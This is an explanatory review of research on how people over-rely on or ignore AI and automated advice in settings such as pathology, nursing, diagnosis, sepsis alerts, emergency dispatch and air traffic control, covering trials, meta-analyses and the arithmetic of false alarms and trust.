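An increase of this size need not make the answers worse. When two independent estimates are equally accurate, the best weight for each is one half, and moving from 0.48 to 0.54 would raise the expected squared error by about half a percent. The best weight in a particular case could be far from one half, because this AI was very good on some images and poor on others. Pathologists could tell good advice from bad to some extent. In a statistical model, the AI's estimate had a coefficient of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of that gap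 would appear even if they couldn't tell the difference, because an unusually inaccurate first estimate is likely to be followed by a better one.

Some of the increase may come from the way Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance. They divided the distance between a pathologist's two estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the AI's. The result is always between zero and one, but it ignores direction. If the unaided estimate was 20%, the AI's was 60% and the final one was 10%, the pathologist moved away from the advice, yet the measure gives 0.17. Estimates also vary randomly over two weeks, and probably vary more when people are rushed. The researchers' statistical model accounts for direction, and it showed the AI's weight rising from 0.41 to 0.48. But noisy first estimates can inflate the AI's apparent weight in that model too.

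Rosbach and colleagues counted a harmful switch when wrong advice turned a correct estimate into an incorrect one. They considered an estimate correct if it and the true figure were on the same side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. Harmful switches occurred in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers concluded that time pressure made the errors more severe, but they did not test the difference statistically. With 19 widely varying cases in each group, it could well be due to chance.

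The AI still helped on average. Estimates made with the AI and a countdown were off by an average of 12.2 points, compared with 13.6 for estimates made with neither. But at the 25% threshold, the AI's advice made 38 correct answers wrong and corrected only 29 wrong ones. A laboratory that looked only at average error would have missed this.

### Some people over-rely consistently

Averages also hide differences between people. Swaroop and colleagues divided players into two equal groups by how often each player followed poor recommendations. In the larger experiment, a player's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, both with and without the countdown. Players who over-relied more also tended to answer faster.

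Following the AI's errors is itself a way of making errors, so to avoid a circular comparison the researchers also classified players on the first half of the session and scored them on the second. Under the countdown, players who had over-relied less in the first half scored higher in the second than both the AI alone and people without an AI. Those who had over-relied more did not beat the AI, so the organisation would get results about as good from the software alone.

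Identifying such people in advance is harder. Swaroop and colleagues asked about the five main personality traits, enjoyment of effortful thinking, and how well people believed they performed under pressure. None of these significantly predicted over-reliance, though the questionnaires were very short. In the smaller experiment, people's behaviour in the first block predicted their behaviour in later blocks only when that first block had the countdown. Only 41 people began without it, so the experiment could have missed a real link in that group. Still, an emergency service that wants to know who over-relies under pressure would do better to observe its staff under pressure than to test them without it.

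The more experienced pathologists gave less weight to the AI's advice. Rosbach and colleagues grouped participants by years of practice, mostly in five-year bands, and the weight given to the AI fell by 0.06 with each step up, which is as large as the effect of the countdown. Only two participants had less than five years' experience, so the study provides little evidence about beginners. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that experienced people may reject accurate advice.

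Confidence also affected reliance on advice. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, participants switched to the system's answer more often when they had been guessing than when they had felt sure, both when the system was right (30% of trials versus 7%) and when it was wrong (33% versus 7%). Their doubt was a fair guide to whether they themselves were wrong, but it did not help them detect the system's errors. The pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates gave the AI slightly less weight. Greater confidence in an aided estimate went with more weight on the AI, but agreeing with the AI may itself have made the pathologists more confident.

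Whether a habit of following advice is a fault depends on the tool. In an earlier face-matching experiment that Hua and colleagues describe, people who trusted automation more were more accurate with its help. Hua and colleagues' own participants reached at most 80% accuracy with a system that was right 92.3% of the time, so on average they would have done better by accepting all its decisions.

### Puzzles, timers and real emergencies

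The differences between alien medicine and emergency work could change the results in either direction. Swaroop and colleagues' players had all the information they needed on the screen and could easily check the AI's explanation against it. Operators in an emergency often have to act on reports that are incomplete or contradict each other. Checking the advice is then slower or impossible, which gives them a stronger reason to follow it.

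The puzzles were also new to everyone, so players had to reason them out step by step. An expert who recognises the situation, as fire commanders mostly do, may form an answer before reading the screen and then anchor on it, even if the software displays its advice immediately. Experienced pathologists gave the AI less weight, which is consistent with this, though Rosbach and colleagues did not record when participants made up their minds. If this is right, experiments with novices overestimate how far early advice would sway an experienced crew and underestimate how often such a crew would ignore correct advice.

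A countdown is a poor imitation of a real deadline. In Swaroop and colleagues' study, players could still answer after it ran out. In luggage screening and face matching, the picture disappeared, which at least stopped people from looking again. But a trauma patient stays in view, and no clock shows how much time is left. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of samples waiting, not from a limit on each one. They also acknowledge that estimating tumour cells lacks the immediate life-or-death consequences of some other medical work.

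Higher stakes could increase reliance on wrong advice. In *Raising the Stakes*, participants with higher stakes tended to keep fewer of their own correct answers when the AI was wrong. The trend had a medium-sized effect, and both groups followed a good deal of wrong advice. One might have expected people with more to lose to check more carefully.

All of these experiments gave people one task at a time. Rosbach and colleagues report that earlier research links automation bias mainly to doing several tasks at once, although it also occurs with a single task. A battle manager may be tracking several aircraft while talking on the radio, and a dispatcher may be typing while a caller shouts, so they have less attention for the evidence even before a deadline limits their time. Hua and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with an automated aid searched medical X-rays less thoroughly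 when short of time. A second task could plausibly make the search even less thorough.

Researchers have begun to test people whose jobs involve these pressures. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) examined AI support for emergency medicine providers making decisions under time pressure. Until there is more such work, it is safer to rely on the direction of the effects than on their size. The increase of 0.06 in the weight of advice comes from experienced specialists working alone, with one image at a time and nobody's life in immediate danger. The figure for an emergency crew could be larger, smaller or negative.

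## What happens when the advice is wrong

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, in their early flight-simulator work on automation bias, distinguished two mistakes that operators make when automation misleads them. An *error of commission* is taking an unneeded action because the automation prompted it. An *error of omission* is failing to take a needed action because the automation did not prompt it. The Patriot crews who approved attacks on friendly aircraft made errors of commission, while the crew of the *Royal Majesty* made an error of omission when they failed to notice that their ship was off course.

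Both errors can come from the habit of not looking beyond automated cues. Skitka and colleagues argued, in a passage that *Black Box Warning* quotes, that these cues make people less likely to "seek out other diagnostic information". An operator who has stopped looking will miss the evidence against a false alarm, as well as an emergency that sets off no alarm.

Errors of omission are harder to guard against, because a silent tool gives the operator nothing in particular to check. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and an alarm sounds for 90% of them and for 10% of the others. It sounds for 140 patients, 95 of them needlessly, so a nurse who checks every alarm finds that about two in three are false. It stays silent for the other 860 patients, five of whom will deteriorate. If the nurse checked all 860 as well, she would find one of these five for every 172 patients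 she examined.

The distinction between wrong advice and a missing warning is less clear when a tool gives every patient a score. A low score for a deteriorating patient is both a wrong signal to move on and a failure to warn.

### Nurses and a misleading prediction

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested how such scores affect nursing judgement, and published the experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. They also describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who later needed emergency care and low concern for those who did not.

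According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), every display showed the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. Participants saw cases under four conditions:

- the patient data alone, with no AI;
- the data with an AI prediction, given as the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care;
- the data with AI annotations that highlighted relevant readings;
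- the data with both the prediction and the annotations.

When the predictions were most correct, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. These percentages are changes in concern relative to how well participants separated emergency from non-emergency patients without AI, not error rates. Suppose that unaided nurses gave emergency patients an average concern rating of 7 and the others an average of 3, a gap of four points. On the most natural reading, a 60% improvement widens the gap to 6.4 points, a 100% loss closes it, and a 120% loss reverses it, so that the nurses are slightly more concerned about the non-emergency patients.

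Misleading predictions led nurses to misjudge even some cases that they handled easily without AI. The nurses and the algorithm had complementary strengths, since some cases that were difficult for the algorithm were easy for the nurses, but the nurses lost this advantage when they saw its prediction. Morey and colleagues say their follow-on analyses suggest that neither laziness nor a conscious decision to defer was the cause. The nurses seemed unable to tell reliably when a prediction was wrong, and the prediction appeared to change how they thought about the patient.

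Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even though they drew attention to data that sometimes contradicted it. Rayo's explanation is that the prediction, a solid red bar, "roundly overwhelmed" any effect they had. Another possible explanation is that the bar gave participants an answer to the question they faced, whereas they still had to interpret an annotated heart rate and weigh it against everything else. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because none of its four conditions showed the prediction less prominently. The annotations were also not an independent check, since even when shown alone they helped performance when the AI did well and harmed it when the AI did badly, though less than the predictions did.

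The large sample makes the overall pattern convincing for nursing students, most of whom were undergraduates, but twelve licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would respond. Participants also rated their concern without treating anyone, so the experiment does not show how often a nurse who gave a misplaced rating would have caught the mistake at the bedside.

### Testing people and tool together

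Morey and colleagues conclude that before organisations deploy AI where lives are at risk, they should, at a minimum, measure how people and the tool perform together and include cases where the tool does well, poorly and very badly. In their method, called Joint Activity Testing, testers have people work through cases across this range with and without the tool, then look at the results separately for each level of tool performance.

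Testers have to choose the cases deliberately because random ones would include too few of the tool's failures. If a tool is badly wrong 2% of the time and 20 people each see ten random cases, they will see about four bad recommendations in total. Most of the Ohio State laboratory's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants.

An average would also hide the danger. If a tool gave its most misleading kind of prediction for one patient in five and its best kind for the rest, average performance would rise by about 26%, using the midpoints of the nurses' results (a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%). But for a fifth of patients, the nurses would no longer be able to tell who was in danger. A hospital therefore needs separate results for each kind of case and an estimate of how common each kind is on its own wards.

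The method depends on testers knowing where the tool fails. Morey and colleagues accept that no test before deployment can cover every situation, and they warn that patching the faults a test reveals can introduce new ones. They would rather put effort into helping staff recognise and recover from unforeseen failures. They also acknowledge that joint testing is slow and expensive and needs expertise. People who see many bad recommendations in an afternoon may also become warier than they would be after months of good ones, so joint tests could underestimate over-reliance.

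*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To make the AI look reliable, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
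|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Part of each drop in accuracy comes from losing a correct suggestion rather than being misled by a wrong one.

### Physicians given deliberately wrong answers

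Language models give advice in fluent prose, which can make an error sound as well reasoned as a correct answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that tested how physicians respond to such errors. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

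Physicians with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The flawed advice also lowered the share of cases in which the physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct, from 90.5% to 76.1%. Both groups had good advice on three of the six cases. If they did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points.

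The physicians had over 12 minutes per case, and consulting the AI was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted it. Bad advice can therefore do harm even without severe time pressure, although such pressure may increase the harm.

Every participant had access to ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Other experiments suggest it can be. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Something similar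 happened with the nurses' annotations.

A later randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce this harm. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The researchers derived the ratings from three other kinds of language model. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

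The result is encouraging, but the group received both cues together, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the case-by-case warnings. The ratings may also be better at exposing planted errors than natural ones. Three models can easily disagree with an error that a researcher has inserted into a fourth model's answer, but all four may make the same error if it comes from how they were trained.

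### Whether a person with a tool beats the better of the two

The benefit of good advice can outweigh the harm of bad advice, so a person with a tool may still do better than the person alone. A stricter test is whether the two together do better than either would alone, which researchers call *synergy*. Without synergy, an organisation would get more accurate decisions by using only the person or only the tool, if it were free to choose.

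*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23, with a plausible range of −0.39 to −0.07). If scores are normally distributed, a *g* of −0.23 puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's scores.

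The result depended heavily on who was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments, in which people used an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
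|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If their errors were independent, the person or the AI would be right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. People chose well between their own answer and the AI's for birds, but badly for reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own answer.

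In tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did somewhat better than either alone, but the gain was not statistically significant (*g* = 0.19). Choosing between "hostile" and "friendly" is a decision task, while drafting a course of action is somewhat like a creative one.

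This evidence mostly concerns older AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). So more capable AI has not made it normal for people with AI to outperform both. However, only 171 of the results included the AI's performance alone, and these experiments may differ from the rest. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

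Trials with clinicians fit the pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians with and without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives their median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it. *From Tool to Teammate* tested 70 clinicians with a system that compared their diagnosis with its own and commented on the differences. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave it second, and 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly higher than the assisted clinicians' scores.

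This does not mean a hospital should leave diagnosis to the software, because the language model in such a trial is given a written case after someone has already examined the patient and chosen the relevant facts. In an emergency, the operator often has to supply those facts while acting on them. The 2024 meta-analysis also excluded tasks that people or AI could do only with each other's help, and some emergency tasks may be like that.

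### When experts do catch the errors

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, set out what synergy requires. They classify every case by whether the person's own judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision are right or wrong. It follows from their definitions that the combination beats the AI alone only if

wrong advice that the person puts right > right advice that the person spoils,

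and beats the person alone only if the advice corrects more of the person's errors than it causes.

The first condition becomes harder to meet as the tool improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct advice that people might wrongly override. Checking a very reliable tool can do harm for the same reason. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap" in their seven clinical case studies, where a much stronger AI discouraged people from correcting it at all.

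Some experts resist bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology on 16 questions each. For each question, they answered on their own, saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with help.

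When the physicians' own answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. The cause is less certain. The physicians were told to judge the sources separately from the answer, but someone who already doubted the answer may have been harder to convince that a source supported it.

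The dermatology physicians had several advantages over the nursing students. Most had finished specialist training, they had committed to an answer before seeing the model's, and the task made them look at the evidence for the model's answer. The nursing students saw only a percentage alongside the data. The two experiments differ in all these ways, so we cannot tell which difference mattered most. But the different results for supported and unsupported answers suggest that expertise protects people much more when a wrong answer looks poorly supported than when it comes with a convincing source.

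Even these physicians did not outperform the model alone. The published counts imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), about five percentage points more often than the physicians who used it. The physicians kept a right answer despite wrong advice in 31 cases, but gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases where the model was right. In 61 of those 67, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not accept the correction.

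## Why operators ignore correct advice

Some operators reject correct advice after reading it, as did the dermatology physicians who kept their wrong answers. Others ignore it without considering it, for example by silencing an alarm because the previous ten were false. Both are under-reliance, but a remedy for one may not help with the other. Bad timing can lead trauma physicians to ignore a recommendation, and fear of liability can make any operator reluctant to follow one, but operators often don't use correct advice even without these problems.

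### Rare events and false alarms

The share of alarms that are true depends on how common the event is (its prevalence), the share of events that set off the alarm (its sensitivity), and the share of other cases in which the alarm stays silent (its specificity):

share of alarms that are true = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)].

For an event present in 1% of cases, an alarm with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity gives

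(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%.

In 10,000 cases with 100 events, the alarm detects 90 events and goes off falsely in 495 of the other 9,900 cases, so about 15% of alarms are true. Detecting every event would raise that share to only 17%, while raising specificity from 95% to 99% would raise it to 48%. Designers can usually raise specificity by setting a higher threshold, but the alarm then misses more events.

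Suppose a nurse needs ten minutes to examine a patient after each alarm. Answering all 585 would take 97.5 hours, or 65 minutes for every real emergency found. On a busy ward, she may do more good by ignoring an alarm and spending that time with patients she already knows are in danger. But if she ignores 20 alarms, and the alarms are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one was real. If a patient with a real emergency then died, an investigator would find that she had ignored a correct warning, even though ignoring it was reasonable given what she knew.

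She does better if she can quickly rule out some of the false alarms. If a 30-second look at the patient lets her dismiss 80% of the false alarms and only 5% of the true ones, the time per emergency found falls from 65 minutes to 25. But she may stop taking even the 30-second look because of *alert fatigue*, the tendency to respond less as alerts pile up.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better with early antibiotics. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

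In the 2021 validation, Epic's sepsis model produced alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. The counts imply that about 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. Staff had often started treatment in good time without the alerts, so only 183 of the 6,971 patients with alerts, or one in 38, had sepsis that staff had not treated promptly. Epic had reported better performance. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

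Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, with the alert threshold set in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Specificity | Flagged visits with sepsis | Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours |
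|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 21 |

The first version, set to catch the same share of cases, was right about only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged, so the new one roughly halved the problem. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet a larger share of MetroHealth's alerts were true because specificity was higher there. The last column looks worse than the one before it because it counts every score above the threshold and requires sepsis to follow within 12 hours. A hospital can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for some hours, but Wong and colleagues point out that this does not make the alerts more accurate.

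Staff do not always ignore alerts when a high share of them are false. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), another sepsis tool, ran in five Johns Hopkins hospitals from 2018 to 2020. About a quarter of the patients it flagged had sepsis, close to the best result for Epic's second version. Yet clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of flagged patients. By contrast, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary on clinical AI, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's alerts in 2023.

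These figures come from different hospitals, and acknowledging an alert is not the same as evaluating a patient. The commentary gives much of the credit to the nurses and intensive-care physicians who helped design TREWS, but also notes that the two tools differed in training data, prediction target and support from hospitals. Alert fatigue still occurred at Johns Hopkins, where clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly after many alerts in the previous 24 hours.

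After statistical adjustment, clinicians who confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours ordered antibiotics a median of 1.85 hours sooner. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes another analysis, of 6,877 patients, that reported effects on mortality. Neither comparison was randomised. Clinicians may respond fastest when they already suspect sepsis, in which case they would have treated those patients sooner even without an alert.

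### Alerts that leave the decision unchanged

A randomised trial avoids this problem by hiding some alerts. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) ran one at Copenhagen's emergency call centre, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. Software analysed calls and estimated every second whether the patient's heart had stopped. Dispatchers saw an alert in a random half of the calls where the software identified a suspected cardiac arrest. They could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle staffed by a physician.

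The trial compared 318 confirmed cardiac arrests in which dispatchers saw the alert with 336 in which they did not. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the alert and 90.5% without it (p = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups, and dispatchers began instructing the caller in resuscitation about equally often (64.8% and 61.9%).

False alarms are one likely reason dispatchers ignore correct alerts. The software had a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 97.4%, but because only 0.7% of the calls it processed concerned a cardiac arrest, just 17.8% of its alerts were true. Dispatchers saw more than four false alerts for every true one.

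For most patients, the true alerts also added little, because dispatchers were about to recognise the arrest anyway. They recognised it an average of 22 seconds after the alert when the software hid the alert, and 20 seconds after when they could see it. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, but the clearest cases of ignored advice are the 22 arrests that dispatchers failed to recognise with a correct alert on the screen.

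The trial was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests without help, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points. The counts are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 6.8.

Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests over the whole study but sent 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7%. That is 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. A city with ambulances to spare might accept this more readily than one where patients are already waiting.

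A later trial among dispatchers had a better result. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied cases in two Swedish regions where an ambulance became free while several low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher pressed a button to compare the patients, and in a random half of cases the screen marked the one at highest risk. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient whose vital signs were worst when the crew later measured them.

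When dispatchers saw the advice, they sent the ambulance to the patient the tool recommended 80.9% of the time. Without the advice, they chose the patient it would have recommended 54.0% of the time, so the advice clearly changed decisions. It is less certain that the advice improved them. Dispatchers were right in 68.3% of 660 situations with advice and 62.5% of 585 without it (p = 0.047), but the trial stopped short of its planned 1,500 situations, and Spangler and colleagues warn that a different random seed in their method for filling in missing data could make the result non-significant.

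Spangler and colleagues suspect that some dispatchers repeated a comparison when the screen showed no recommendation, apparently to get one. They excluded 350 repeated or unfinished comparisons, and 200 of these had begun in the group without advice, more than chance would explain.

Several differences could explain the contrast with Copenhagen. The Swedish dispatchers had asked for help with a choice they could not avoid, whereas the Copenhagen alert interrupted a call and was usually false. The Swedish dispatchers also had less reason to prefer their own judgement, since their unaided choices were right 62.5% of the time, not much better than the 55.7% expected from picking patients at random. Following the advice also required no extra resources, because one ambulance would go to one of the patients either way.

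The dispatchers still overruled some good advice. Always following the tool would have given 72.2% correct decisions, about four points more than they achieved. They overruled it in only 19% of situations, so in those situations they were right about 20 points less often than the tool would have been. The screen also showed whether the tool's confidence was high or low, but dispatchers followed high-confidence advice only slightly more often (81.7%) than low-confidence advice (80.3%). The tool's choice was right in 78.5% of high-confidence situations and 67.4% of low-confidence ones.

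Sepsis trials have had mixed results too. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing research, summarises a trial by Scott and colleagues in which sites turned on an alert for septic shock in random order. The main measure of early treatment was about 39% with or without the alert, and patients did not get antibiotics materially sooner.

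A much simpler alert did better in Saudi Arabia. It needed no machine learning and went off when a patient met at least two of three criteria. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) describes a trial with 60,055 patients, in which Yaseen Arabi and colleagues introduced the alert at different times in 45 wards of five hospitals. Fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alert was in use. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the hospitals had trained ward staff to respond, and expected the patient's nurse and physician to acknowledge and document each alert. In another trial covered by the internal medicine review, an emergency department combined its sepsis alert with an automatic message to a pharmacist, and the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3.

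In both trials, the alert came with an expected response or went to a second person who could act on it. That may matter more than the accuracy of the prediction, but neither trial tested the alert on its own.

### Advice that conflicts with the operator's own approach

Operators may also reject advice because they would have solved the problem differently. Two air traffic controllers can keep the same pair of aircraft apart safely, one by turning an aircraft and the other by changing its altitude. *Strategic Conformance* (Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn, 2016) uses the term in its title for the match between a tool's way of solving a problem and the operator's own.

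To test whether air traffic controllers are more likely to accept advice that matches their own way of solving a problem, researchers recorded how controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft in a simulator. They later gave the same controllers disguised versions of the same traffic, with advice presented as coming from automation. Some of the advice was the controller's own earlier solution, and some was a colleague's different but workable one. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, rated them higher and responded to them faster.

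Since the colleague's solutions also worked, the controllers who turned them down were often rejecting good advice. They weren't necessarily being stubborn, because a controller who follows a familiar plan knows what should happen next and can notice sooner if it doesn't. An unfamiliar plan may need closer watching, which takes up some of the time saved in finding it.

Agreement can also raise trust when there is no correct answer. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, asked 263 people without medical training to choose which of two casualties to treat. They then showed each person the choice a simulated decision maker made in a similar case. When that choice matched the participant's own, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation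 to AI Systems* (2025) extends the link to people's willingness to delegate medical triage decisions.

In Smith and colleagues' pilot study, agreement with the AI had a small effect on trust, explaining about 2% of the variation among participants recruited on Reddit and 5% among those from Mechanical Turk. Participants gave ratings and never had to follow or reject advice. Smith and colleagues also say that explanations had most effect when people already agreed with the AI, but the interaction between explanations and agreement was not significant in their statistical model.

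Operators who trust a tool because it agrees with them may be relying on one that can't correct their mistakes. For example, a physician who is right 80% of the time might try two tools for a yes-or-no diagnosis. The first copies her reasoning so closely that it always gives the same answer she does, even when she is wrong. The second is right 95% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of hers, so it agrees with her only 77% of the time. If she trusts whichever tool agrees with her more often, she will choose the first, which can never correct her. In 100 cases, the second would on average disagree with her 23 times and be right in 19 of them.

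A physician's agreement with the tool is useful evidence of the tool's accuracy only if she later learns that they were both right. Even then, it mostly shows that the tool can handle cases she can handle herself. To find out whether it can correct her, she would have to check who was right in the cases where they disagreed.

Clinicians using TREWS dismissed 712 (29%) of 2,463 promptly evaluated alerts for patients who did have sepsis and went on to receive a substantial course of antibiotics. They were more likely to dismiss an alert if the patient lacked key symptoms of sepsis. That is understandable, since the missing symptoms suggested the patient did not have sepsis, but these are also the patients in whom clinicians are most likely to miss it without help.

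Matching the operator's approach therefore makes more sense for some decisions than for others. If several plans are equally safe, a tool may as well offer the one the controller would prefer, and the controller will probably accept it faster. In diagnosis or aircraft identification, a tool that adapts its answer to the operator's habits can no longer correct those habits.

### Loss of trust after a visible error

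A mistake should lower an operator's estimate of a tool's reliability, and should lower it more when the operator has less experience with the tool. One simple estimate of reliability is the number of correct recommendations plus one, divided by the total number plus two. After nine correct recommendations and no errors, the estimate is 91%. One error lowers it to 83%, and it takes ten more correct recommendations to return it to 91%. After 99 correct recommendations, a single error lowers the estimate only from 99% to 98%. A new tool that fails in its first week therefore loses much more trust than an established one, even if the operator reasons correctly.

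In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. People trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes increased both trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve the trust, so an explanation can turn under-reliance into over-reliance.

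Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson found in 2006 that people lost more trust in an aid when it failed at something they could easily do themselves. An operator may reason that a tool that gets an easy case wrong must be hopeless at hard ones. That inference is unreliable when different cases are difficult for people and for software, as they were for the nurses and the algorithm in the Ohio State experiment.

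Trust can recover, but slowly. In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated juice pasteurisation plant, using automatic or manual control. When a pump developed a fault, people's trust fell, and it returned only gradually over later trials. These people could see how well the plant was running as they worked, but a dispatcher may never learn whether the patient in a dismissed alert had a cardiac arrest. In the earlier example, it took ten correct recommendations to restore trust. If operators learn the outcome in only one case out of five, it would take about 50. If they stop looking at the advice altogether, they may never see enough successes to change their minds.

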